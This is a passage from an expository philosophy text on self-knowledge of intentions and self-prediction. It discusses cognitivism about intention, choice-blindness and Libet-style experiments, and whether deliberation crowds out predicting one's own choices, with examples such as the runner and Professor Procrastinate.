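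Saying that the cyclist intends only to try helps no more here than it did with the forgetful man and his bills. Thompson's reply fits the cyclist less well than the copier, because at four in the afternoon the cyclist is still at his desk, and it is a stretch to say he is already in the middle of stopping at the bookshop. Thompson would accept that he is, because he thinks anyone who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it, even if only faintly.

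Setiya's response can account for the cyclist, but it makes cognitivism much weaker. Suppose that deciding to stop raises the cyclist's confidence that he will stop from 5 per cent to 40 per cent. He has an intention, and his confidence has risen as Setiya expects, but someone who needs the book tonight still can't rely on him to buy it. Setiya and others have also suggested that the will is a capacity to know what one will do, and that forgetfulness, for example, can interfere with it. This view keeps the connection between intending and knowing when nothing interferes, but gives up the claim that every intention includes a full belief.

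Cognitivists also have to explain why a person may believe that she will act before she has enough evidence that she will. Grice complained that deciding would become "licensed wishful thinking." Velleman and Gilbert Harman replied that a person may adopt a belief if she knows that adopting it will make it true. Rae Langton and others have objected that this makes intention resemble faith. For example, a man at the edge of a chasm might have no evidence that he can jump across, but know that he would succeed if he believed he could. It is not obvious that he can simply adopt that belief, or that it would be rational to do so.

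Setiya suggests that people may not need prior evidence when they know how to do what they intend. This would explain why the runner can be confident of tying her shoes but not of jumping a chasm. It can't be the whole answer, because the cyclist knows how to stop at a bookshop.

### Transparency, decision and self-interpretation

The cyclist can easily say what he intends, even though he can't say whether he will do it. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran proposed an explanation of how people know what they intend. If someone asks the runner whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky rather than into her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what she intends to do on Monday morning, she can answer by deciding what to do then. Moran calls such questions transparent, because a person answers a question about her mind by considering something else. This would explain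 why people normally take her word for what she intends, since she answers by making up her mind and nobody else can do that for her.

Transparency works best when she has not yet decided. If she decided on Friday and her friend asks on Sunday, she normally just remembers. She could decide again, but a plan is useful partly because she doesn't have to.

Considering what to do can also fail to produce an intention. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit and still intend to smoke after dinner, so her conclusion is a poor guide to what she intends. And sometimes reasons do not settle the question. If the river route and the park route are equally good, the runner cannot learn which one she intends to take by thinking about them, but she will know once she has picked one.

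Sarah Paul, in *How We Know What We Intend* (2012), agrees with Moran that people do not normally discover their intentions by looking inward, but she thinks his account suits belief better than intention. In her account, people know their intentions mainly through deciding. They are usually aware of making a decision, and deciding to do something normally leaves them intending to do it. The runner can therefore know she intends to take the river route because she knows she has decided to. On Sunday, she can know what she still intends by remembering Friday's decision.

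This account handles the cases of the smoker and the two routes better than transparency does, but a past decision is imperfect evidence of a present intention. The runner may have decided on Friday and lost interest on Saturday, so her memory of deciding would mislead her. People also do many things intentionally without a decision they could remember, such as reaching for the kettle as they do every morning.

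Other philosophers think knowing one's own intentions is much more like knowing someone else's. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves and about others by much the same methods. Peter Carruthers defended a modern version in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). On his view, the runner may hear the words "I'll go running" in her head, but she still has to interpret them, since the same words could express a decision, a hope or a daydream. She does this using what she knows about her situation and past behaviour, so quickly that the answer seems to come directly.

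Self-interpretation can easily explain why people are sometimes wrong about their own intentions. The psychologist Daniel Wegner, whom Newstead quotes, argued that people looking back on an action may construct an intention that fits it and then assume they had it all along. Newstead replies that this concerns memories of past intentions, and that a person who intends to brush her teeth and then does so has no trouble saying what she intends. Her reply holds for ordinary cases, but it is less reassuring about cases in which a person would like to think well of herself, which may include the runner's Sunday plans.

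Self-interpretation is a less convincing account of how people know their intentions at the moment of decision. The runner puts her shoes by the door because she has decided to run, so she does not need to see them there to know that she has decided. If she has to ask herself whether she really meant "I'll go running," she may not have decided yet. Carruthers could answer that she has interpreted her inner speech by the time she fetches the shoes, and her feeling of certainty does not rule this out.

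A person may also know her intentions in different ways. On Friday, the runner may know that she intends to run because she has just decided to. On Sunday, she may notice that she has accepted a late drink without thinking about the morning, and conclude that she no longer intends to run. Her friend at the table could have drawn the same conclusion from her behavior.

### From the intention to the run

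Even if the runner knows on Sunday that she intends to run, she needs to know more than that to know that she will run. Newstead describes a simple account in which an agent knows what she will do if three conditions hold: she has the intention in a certain kind of situation, intentions of that kind reliably lead to the act in such situations unless something intervenes, and she is aware of both her intention and her situation. Deciding can give the runner the intention and her awareness of it, but it does not make the intention reliable.

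For Monday's run, reliability depends on several further premises:

- she will not change her mind overnight;
- she will remember the plan when it is time to act;
- she will be able to run, and nothing will prevent her;
- when the alarm rings, the intention will be enough to get her out of bed.

The cyclist lacks the premise about remembering, and the carbon copier lacks the one about being able. The runner can rely on her memory and is able to run, but her record on cold, dark mornings is evidence against the last premise.

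People do not usually check such premises before they say what they are going to do, and perhaps they don't have to. Christopher Peacocke compares acting with seeing: a person may trust her eyes unless she has reason to doubt them, and she may likewise assume that her body is moving as she intends. Someone recently paralysed cannot assume this. Peacocke's account concerns actions already under way, and Newstead thinks it would need revising to cover plans. If it does extend to them, the teacher may assume that she will write what she has planned, but the runner may not assume that she will carry out her plan, because her eight mornings in bed are a reason for doubt.

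In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić argues that a person can believe she will do something without knowing that her intention will be effective, as long as she knows that carrying it out is up to her. Getting out of bed is up to the runner, so despite her record she might believe that she will run. This is close to how people think when they seriously mean to change. But the runner's friend cannot reason this way, because Monday's run is not up to the friend. She has to ask how often the runner gets up on such mornings. The runner has to ask the same thing if she wants to know how likely she is to run, and her friend may answer more accurately because the friend doesn't have to talk herself into getting up.

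## Do reports of intention match what brings the act about?

Suppose the runner does get up on Monday, and tells her friend that she came because she sleeps better when she runs. She may have intended to run, as she said on Sunday, and still be wrong about why she got up. Perhaps it was because the heating had come on early. She may also be wrong about when she decided, if she thinks she did so as the alarm rang but had been leaning towards it since she woke at five. Neither mistake would mean that she was wrong about what she intended. Psychologists and neuroscientists have good evidence that people are often wrong about why they chose, weaker evidence that they are wrong about when, and much less evidence that they are wrong about what they intend.

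### Why people chose as they did

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they were used to looking at everything before choosing. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

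Some of the shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. That worry applies less to an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various things. Students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

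Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. If so, an onlooker with the same ideas about what is plausible should give the same explanations.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Nisbett and Bellows varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the application, said how such details would affect their own judgements.

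The readers' explanations of how much they liked the applicant closely matched the onlookers' guesses, with a correlation of 0.89. But they had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects of the details, which is no better than chance. The readers explained their judgments of her intelligence far more accurately, with a correlation of 0.94, but the onlookers' guesses were more accurate still, at 0.98. Most people know that good grades make someone seem clever and can say so without examining their own thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's.

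These correlations compare averages, and each woman read only one version of the application, so the researchers could not tell whether a particular reader who blamed the spilled coffee was right about herself. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the readers had some access to the causes of their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. A shopper who praises the weave may be partly right, since she might have rejected all four pairs if the weave had been poor.

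The evidence still shows that people can sincerely give a reason that made no difference and miss one that did, but not that they are wrong about what they are doing. The shoppers knew which pair they had picked and that they were trying to pick the best one. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and usually know more about their own plans than an observer does.

Mistakes about causes can still lead to a wrong forecast. Insomniacs in one of Nisbett's earlier studies blamed stress or anxiety for their poor sleep and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room or irregular hours. If the runner makes the same kind of mistake about why she stays in bed, she will watch for the wrong signs on Sunday evening. Her friend may make it too, unless the friend has kept a record.

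### Accepting someone else's answer as one's own

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants failed to notice most of the swaps, and some explained their choice by describing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

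Few people have much at stake in a choice between two strangers' faces. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried the method on political opinions during Sweden's 2010 general election. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a 100-millimetre line, from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right. They also rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased." For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of ratings that favoured the other side and stuck it over the originals.

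The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked each person to justify about four of them. Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to justify, and 47 per cent corrected none. Those who made corrections said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one suspected a trick. People who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views missed as many changes as everyone else.

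When the experimenter added up the answers, 92 per cent of participants accepted a false total that put them on the opposite side from where they had started. They then marked their voting intention again. On average, the mark had moved about 16 millimetres towards the false total, compared with less than 2 millimetres towards the true total among people whose answers the experimenter had left alone. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 per cent were open to changing sides, but this figure includes the 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after.

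The change in voting intentions may not be typical. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered the answers of participants in Argentina and found no such change. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept some trace of their original opinion.

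The Swedish voters who changed sides may have reported their intentions correctly both times. A woman who marked the left at the start and the right at the end had, in between, read what looked like her own opinions, argued for several of them aloud, and reconsidered. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that used false feedback, suggests that participants look at their survey answers and infer the reasons behind them. This fits Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, at least for opinions they may never have put into words before, such as those about petrol tax.

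A plan usually leaves more evidence than a mark on a questionnaire does. If the runner's friend insists that they agreed on half past seven, the runner may believe her. But it would be much harder to convince the runner that she had planned to stay in bed, because she remembers refusing a drink and can see her shoes by the door. Similar evidence may have protected some of the Swedish voters from being misled. About half of those whose voting intention did not change said they had ignored the total because of their ideology or past votes.

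### When the decision happens

The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet tried to find out when people become aware of intending to move. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, report results from five students, who went through the following steps:

1. A student watches a spot of light that travels round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds, and lets it complete one full turn.
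2. At any time after that, she flicks her fingers or wrist. She is supposed to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to move.
3. Electrodes on her forearm record when the muscle becomes active, which counts as time zero.
4. She then reports where the spot was when she first felt the urge to move.
5. Electrodes on her scalp record her brain activity. A single recording is too noisy to use, so the researchers line up 40 recordings at time zero and average them.

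The averaged brain recording contains a slow change in voltage before the movement, which neuroscientists call the readiness potential. When students reported no planning, it began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which is about 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. When they had planned some of the movements, the readiness potential began about a second before the muscle became active and about 800 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts even a spontaneous movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it.

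To see how accurately students could use the clock, the researchers also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random times. On average, students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early. They also placed their movements about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. These errors are too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds. But the researchers could check the reported time of a pulse against its actual time, and they had no such check for an urge.

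A longer gap would be harder to attribute to the clock, and *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported one of several seconds. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. They pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they felt like it, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. In almost nine cases out of ten, they reported deciding within the second before pressing.

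The researchers trained a computer program to recognise patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. In a region at the front of the brain, the patterns contained information about which hand the participant would use seven seconds before the participant reported deciding. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity, so the real lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

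At that stage, the program was at most about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The early activity might reflect a slight leaning towards one hand, which a person could still reverse. It might also determine the choice more fully than the scanner can detect. In a press release carried by the German service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a choice that these regions have prepared.

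### Does the readiness potential show a decision?

Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) offered a different explanation of Libet's curve. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity help determine when they move. The instruction to move at some point adds a weak push, and the person moves when the combined activity crosses a threshold.

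Each recording that Libet used ended with a movement, so on this model each ended just after brain activity had reached a high point. Because brain activity changes gradually, it was probably already rising shortly before that point. Averaging 40 such recordings therefore produces a smooth upward curve, even if no decision to move had yet occurred in the brain when the curve began. Similarly, a river's average water level would climb steadily in the days before fifty floods, but anyone who watched the river all year would also see many rises that did not end in a flood.

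Libet and colleagues had considered a similar idea in 1983, but answered that something would still have to start the build-up where the averaged curve begins. Schurger's model does not need such a trigger, because the starting point may come from how researchers select and average the recordings. On his account, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* points out that this is close to when people report the urge.

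Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked, but also had to press it as fast as possible when they heard a sound. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, the fastest responses to the sound followed a slow voltage change that had begun well before it. Participants could not have been preparing for a sound they did not expect, so their brain activity was probably already near the threshold by chance.

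If the curve comes from random fluctuations, it should be weak or absent when people have reasons for choosing. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people, who saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In some rounds they chose which charity they wanted to give $1,000 to. In other rounds both charities received $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of round.

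People took 2.3 seconds on average when the choice mattered and about 1 second when it was arbitrary. When the choice mattered, 91 per cent of their presses agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities, compared with 52 per cent when it was arbitrary. A clear readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered. This difference in readiness potential remained when the researchers compared the people who were quickest at the choices that mattered with those who were slowest at the arbitrary ones.

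Maoz and colleagues have better evidence that the readiness potential differs between arbitrary and important choices than that it is absent before important ones. Their first test for its absence was inconclusive. When they measured the signal against a different baseline, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential as if there was one. Five of the 18 participants showed a significant change in voltage before important choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Even so, it is risky to generalise from a flick of the wrist to a choice for which someone has reasons.

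### Spontaneous movements and plans

Libet's students had agreed to flick their wrists when they took part, and as the spot began to circle, they knew they would do so within seconds, before they felt any urge to move. The urge, which came 200 milliseconds before the movement, determined only the exact moment, which they had been instructed to leave open. In Bratman's terms, they had a partial plan and filled in the last detail later. The experiment depended on their being able to say what they were going to do and then do it.

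The runner's plan leaves much less to decide in the moment, since she has already chosen seven o'clock and has reasons to run. Her brain will no doubt be active before she gets up, and some of that activity may come before she is aware of deciding to get up. Sunday's decision would still be relevant, because it is the reason the alarm is ringing and may also be one of the causes of that brain activity.

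Libet and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to acts that follow deliberation. They also thought that people could still stop a movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it began, and some of their students reported suppressing urges to move. Maoz's participants did weigh reasons, but only for a couple of seconds. None of these experiments tracked a plan overnight, so they cannot show how often a person who sincerely says on Sunday that she will run on Monday does so.

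## Can you predict a choice that is still yours to make?

Researchers with a brain scanner could forecast which hand a person was about to use, though only slightly better than by guessing. The person could have tried to forecast it too, but she was also the one choosing. A woman who has ordered soup at the same café every Friday for a year is in the same position when she opens the menu. Her waiter might put the chance that she orders soup at 95 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether she can assign a probability to her own choice while she is still making up her mind.

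Hampshire and Hart held only that she can't be certain what she will order until she has decided. In 1977, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn went further. He thought it absurd for someone to have any probability for a thing she can do or not do as she pleases. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a similar view, which is usually known by the slogan in the paper's title. On this view, while she is choosing between soup and pie, she should have no credence, high or low, that she will order the soup. Levi says that such a credence would be a "useless epiphenomenon," meaning that it could play no part in her decision. He does not say that she would contradict herself by having one.

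Levi also defends a weaker thesis, which rules out only certainty about the choice. A diner may think she will very likely order soup, but she has to regard each dish as something she might still order. By certainty, Levi means more than probability 1. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads would settle at a half with probability 1, but it would still be possible for it not to.

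Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now. On Thursday she can think she is 95 per cent likely to have soup on Friday, because she is not choosing yet.

### What a bet on one's own choice measures

The case for the stronger thesis starts from a way of measuring credences. In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that the strength of a belief is how far a person will act on it, and that bets are a good test. A person who will pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains has a credence in rain of 0.3. Ramsey thought that people make such bets all the time, and that someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

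Suppose the woman in the café values soup at 10 and pie at 8, and a friend offers her bets, in the same units, that she will order the pie.

| Bet on pie | Net gain if she orders pie | Value of pie with the bet | Value of soup without it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 5 | 4 | 12 | 10 | Takes the bet and orders pie |
| Costs 0.25, pays 1.25 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Declines and orders soup |

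Both bets have the same odds, since each costs a fifth of what it pays. If they were bets on rain, she would take both when her credence in rain was above 0.2 and neither when it was below. Here she takes one and declines the other, so no single credence can explain what she does. She is responding to the size of the prize. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains that a bet on an act she is choosing now adds a reward to that act, so it can show what she prefers but not how likely she thinks she is to perform the act.

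Levi also argues from bets on the dish she prefers. If the friend offers a bet on soup that costs 0.99 and pays 1, she should take it, because she can order the soup and collect. The same is true at any price below 1, so if her bets measured her credence, she would have to be certain of ordering soup. By the weaker thesis, pie would then no longer be an option. Levi objects that a theory of rational choice is supposed to pick out the better options from those available, and here only the best would be available.

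Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, rejects the thesis and thinks this argument is mistaken. He argues that if she has any doubt that she will order the soup after taking the bet, she would be foolish to pay 0.99 for the chance of 1. Levi replies that "take the bet and order soup" is a single thing she can choose. If she doubts whether she would carry it out, then soup is not an option in Levi's sense, and she is forecasting rather than deciding.

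His reply works for a choice made at a café table, but not for the runner on Sunday evening. She can accept a bet on Monday's run, but she can't choose the bet and the run together because the run has to wait until morning. The price she would pay for the bet is therefore some evidence of how likely she thinks she is to run, provided the stake is too small to influence whether she does.

### Does she have a credence anyway?

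Rabinowicz accepts that bets may not measure her credence in the café, but he denies that this means she has none. If the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to order pie, bets are a bad way to find out how likely she thought it was before the offer. Similarly, a cold thermometer changes the temperature of a thimbleful of tea, but the tea had a temperature before anyone measured it.

Spohn and Levi also argue that such a credence would be useless. White agrees in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, using the example of someone deciding whether to get out of bed who thinks she will probably stay there. Her prediction can't be a reason to get up, because if it persuaded her to, she would no longer be likely to stay. It can't be a reason to stay either, because she thinks it is up to her whether the prediction turns out wrong.

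But a credence that is useless for one decision can still help with another. If the friend is deciding whether to ask for bread, "probably soup, but give me a minute" is a good answer.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the thesis would also rule out credences about things other than the choice itself. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will worry, although other people can. Probability theory provides rules for changing credences as evidence comes in, but on Spohn and Levi's view they would disappear when he started to deliberate and return when he finished, without any new evidence. He also seems better placed than anyone to predict what he will do, because he knows his own mind,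 makes the choice himself and is the first to know what it is.

The American philosopher James M. Joyce also criticises the thesis, but Liu and Price think that he and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts some states as beliefs that Ramsey would have counted as intentions. If a person is leaning towards soup, Joyce would say she has a kind of belief that she will order it, though he accepts that she has no credence in Ramsey's sense. He also holds that a rational person who is deliberating can "legitimately ignore" any evidence about what she is likely to do, which is much of what Levi's supporters wanted.

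### An unfinished calculation

A second paper, Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), uses Moran's idea of transparency to answer Hájek. The woman in the café consults her memory to find out whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, but when someone asks what she is going to order, she considers the food rather than what she has ordered before. Liu and Price argue that considering the question this way takes the place of looking at herself from the outside, as evidence of what she will do.

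They compare her to a detective. Until lunchtime, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75 per cent confident would now be misleading, but she has not yet arrived at another figure. The constable, who missed the evidence, may still have a settled opinion, so the person who knows most can be the one with no credence to report. Such gaps in credence are common, and nobody thinks they threaten probability theory.

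The comparison fits the garden case better than the café case. Miss Marple's 75 per cent is out of date because of what she found at lunch. The woman with the menu may have learned nothing new, in which case the old 95 per cent is as good a forecast as it was on Thursday. She can also still remember it. Liu and Price could reply that what she remembers is only a record of an earlier credence, like the last time shown on an airport arrivals board while its tiles are turning. They admit that whether to call it a credence is partly a matter of definition. They also imagine an agent whose phone keeps a running estimate of what he will do next. If the estimate counts as his, then he has credences about his choices while he is making them.

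So the stronger thesis holds for credences as Ramsey measured them, but she can still know that she usually has soup, and say so when asked. She just can't use this knowledge to find out whether the soup is worth having today.

### The odds of failing at something that is up to oneself

Choosing soup is easy, and nobody orders it and then fails to follow through. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that the real puzzle concerns choices that are hard to carry out. She borrows two cases from Marušić's *Evidence and Agency*:

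- A woman is thinking about running a marathon. She has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions, so there seems to be a 30 per cent chance that she will stick to the training.
- Another woman always keeps her exercise resolutions, but the race has more applicants than places. A lottery gives her a 30 per cent chance of getting in.

A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first woman's training, unlike the lottery, depends on what she decides. Vavova thinks the first woman would be mistaken to treat her training like a lottery, and that doing so might make her fail.

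Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. A person deciding whether to give up smoking needs to know how often smokers relapse, or she may try to stop in a stressful month with nobody to help her. But the relapse rate has a different significance for her than for a bookmaker. Vavova suggests two ways to explain this. One is that the person deciding may be less confident of failing than the odds suggest, because the outcome is up to her. The other is that she should treat those odds as a weaker estimate than the odds in a lottery.

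The first suggestion is hard to accept. Her past resolutions were all up to her too, and she kept 30 per cent of them, so the record already reflects whatever difference her freedom makes. The second is more plausible, because a handful of past attempts is a much weaker basis for a probability than the rules of a lottery, but this is also true for the bookmaker.

Vavova also applies the puzzle to a woman considering a career in philosophy, where by one estimate women hold about 17 per cent of full-time posts. She may give up too early if she goes by the statistics, but she seems irrational if she ignores them. This case combines features of both marathon examples, because her persistence is up to her, while the loneliness and discrimination that Vavova mentions are largely caused by other people.

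Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, point to another difference between the lottery and the training. A runner can decide to run if she wins a place, or if her ankle is sound on the day. "I'll run if I still feel like it" is not really a decision to run. An injured ankle would give her a reason not to run, but simply wanting to stay in bed would not. So she can't make her decision depend on whether she is reluctant later, as she can with the lottery or her ankle.

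### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented a case that sharpens the problem. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He could accept and write the review on time, which would be best. But he knows from long experience that if he accepts, he will probably put it off until it is far too late. That would be worse than declining and letting the editor ask someone else.

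Levi's thesis does not help the professor. As White points out, he is deciding whether to accept, and his forecast is about a different choice, whether to write the review when he has an evening free and doesn't feel like writing. Philosophers called actualists think that what he would in fact do later bears on whether he should accept now. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best thing he can do.

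One way to decide is to compare the expected values of accepting and declining. Suppose a review on time is worth 10, declining is worth 4, and accepting without delivering is worth 0. If the chance that he will write the review is *p*, then accepting is worth 10*p* on average, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.4. His record of one review in five suggests that *p* is about 0.2, so he should decline.

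Marušić objects to settling the matter this way. Writing the review is up to the professor, so he should settle whether he will write it by weighing the reasons for and against. If he settles it by consulting his record, he is evading the decision. On Marušić's view, if the professor seriously decides to write the review, he may believe that he will despite his record, just as the runner may believe that she will run.

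Marušić and Schwenkler defend this by comparing a commentator who concludes that a politician will run for office and win with a person who concludes that she will run a marathon. The commentator is trying to match facts that don't depend on his reasoning. The runner is making up her mind, and whether her conclusion is true depends partly on her having reached it. They therefore think her conclusion doesn't need the same support from evidence. If she had to go by the evidence, she might end up thinking "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't," which they regard as incoherent.

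They do not claim that she would *know* she will run. Someone who does a long sum correctly but has good evidence that she often makes mistakes in such sums doesn't know the answer. In their view, a 20 per cent chance of failure prevents the runner from knowing what she will do in the same way.

### Belief or hope

Grice's complaint about wishful thinking seems to apply here too. The professor would like to be a person who writes his reviews, and on Marušić's view he may believe that he is one. Marušić can answer that a wishful thinker believes something she can't affect, such as that she will win the lottery, whereas the professor can make his belief true by writing the reviews.

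The answer confuses what he can do in October with what he can do today. White notes that someone in this position suspects he will later ignore any resolution he makes now. He can accept that he will make the choice later, and be fully responsible for it, and still see that he cannot settle it now. The professor's problem lies in his will, and declining to predict it does not make it any better.

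Marušić thinks the professor should treat his record as evidence of how difficult the job is, and plan accordingly. If the difficulty is great, he may have to do something to make his word credible before he accepts. This is sensible advice, but an easy task can still carry a high risk of failure. Suppose the book is short and he could review it in two pleasant afternoons, yet he has failed to start such reviews nineteen times out of twenty. The effort required is then almost no indication that he will fail, so he has to consider the chance of failure itself.

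In *Hope*, Rioux traces the problem to two plausible claims: that people should believe only what their evidence supports, and that a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out. Marušić gives up the first claim, while Rioux gives up the second and proposes that a serious decision can rest on hope.

Rioux describes Betsy, who has a poor record of exercise and has decided to run a marathon. Betsy tries different training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach. She neither believes that she will finish nor believes that she won't, yet it would be strange to say that she isn't serious. For Rioux, hoping means wanting something, believing that it is possible but not certain, and keeping one's attention on the possibility. This attention helps Betsy look for ways to succeed and stops her from seeing every early morning as wasted.

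Rioux's proposal explains how someone can commit herself to a project without deceiving herself about the odds. It also suits someone whose failure would mostly hurt herself. But hope is a poor guide to whether she should take on the project. Even if the professor sincerely hopes to write the review, the editor would do better to ask someone else. Once he had accepted, hope would be useful if it led him to set aside a weekend for the work.

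### Planning around one's faults

If prediction has a place in practical reasoning, the professor can be right to decline. White thinks many cases are like this. Suppose you want to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from past calls that you will probably say something cruel. You could ring her and be kind, but it still seems right to send an email instead.

Marušić worries that, if predictions can limit what we decide, weighty reasons will count for less just because we are weak. White answers with the example of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green expects that if he goes in, he will leave without confessing. That counts against going in, but it may still be right for him to do so because a confession matters so much. In the professor's case, if the best outcome were worth 100 and the other numbers stayed the same, a chance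 of success of just over 4 per cent would justify trying.

But White does not think the sums always give the right answer. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he decides to tell it tonight, when it will make him popular. If he is right about himself, this may turn out better than telling it next month for no benefit, but he seems to be using his fault as an excuse.

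To separate Pierre from the person who sends the email, White compares three courses of action:

1. the best course, such as ringing and being kind, or keeping the secret;
2. the second-best course, such as sending an email, or telling the secret now;
3. the worst course, such as ringing and being cruel, or telling the secret later to no purpose.

Under White's rule, a reason for preferring the second-best course to the worst can justify taking the second-best only if it is not also a reason for preferring it to the best. Sparing your mother's feelings meets this condition, because a kind call would spare them too. Popularity does not, because it is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret rather than keep it, and he already knows this reason is not good enough. White thinks Pierre might be justified if he instead told the secret now because he expected to let it slip later in a way that would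 harm his friend more.

The rule gives a sensible answer for the professor. He may decline so that the book gets reviewed on time, since that would also have happened if he had accepted and written the review. But he may not use his record as an excuse to free up the weekends he would have spent writing it.

### One's own faults and other people's

Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, think that Marušić and White both apply one standard to a person's own weaknesses and another to other people's. Suppose someone is considering a well-paid job as a firefighter, knowing that she is less brave than the person who will get it if she declines. If she were advising the fire service about another candidate, she would mention that candidate's lack of courage. Schwenkler and Bierson argue that she should give her own lack of courage the same weight, and that Marušić's view would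 not allow this.

Marušić could say that a firefighter's courage is up to her, unlike a stranger's. That gives her a reason to try to become braver. But the people inside a burning building need an accurate forecast just as much whether it is about her or another firefighter.

Schwenkler and Bierson argue against White's rule with a case in which a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you complete a marathon in six months. You expect to give up the training, and registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. Suppose it would be best to accept and finish the race. The recital is a reason to decline rather than accept and fail, but it is also a reason to decline rather than accept and succeed, so under White's rule it can't help to justify declining at all. They find this incredible, and the rule does seem too strict, since a parent who knows she will probably abandon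 the training can surely count the recital as a reason to decline.

They explain Pierre's mistake differently, using a distinction from Anscombe. Some considerations point to good or bad results, as when moving a box would make a shelf fall. Others, such as rules, rights and promises, limit what a person may consider. A chess player who has already moved her king can't castle, however many pieces it would save. Pierre treats the betrayal as a bad result and tries to get the best price for it, but his friend's trust should have stopped him from considering the price. It would be just as wrong for him to betray the friend tonight because he expected someone else to do it next month.

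This treats a person's own faults the same way as other people's, and it explains why predicting oneself seems harmless on Mother's Day but shabby in Pierre's case. It applies less clearly to another of White's examples, a man with high cholesterol who expects to abandon his diet and so orders the extra-cheese pizza. He has made no promise, and nobody has a right to have him eat salad. If there is something wrong with his reasoning, it is easier to identify with White's rule.

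### Certain, and still up to you

Most of these people predict that they will do something they think they shouldn't. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) thinks philosophers have focused too much on such unhappy cases and drawn the wrong lesson from them. In happy cases, people confidently predict that they will do what they also think they should do, such as taking a job or marrying a partner. Hieronymi uses these happy cases to argue against a view that descends from Immanuel Kant.

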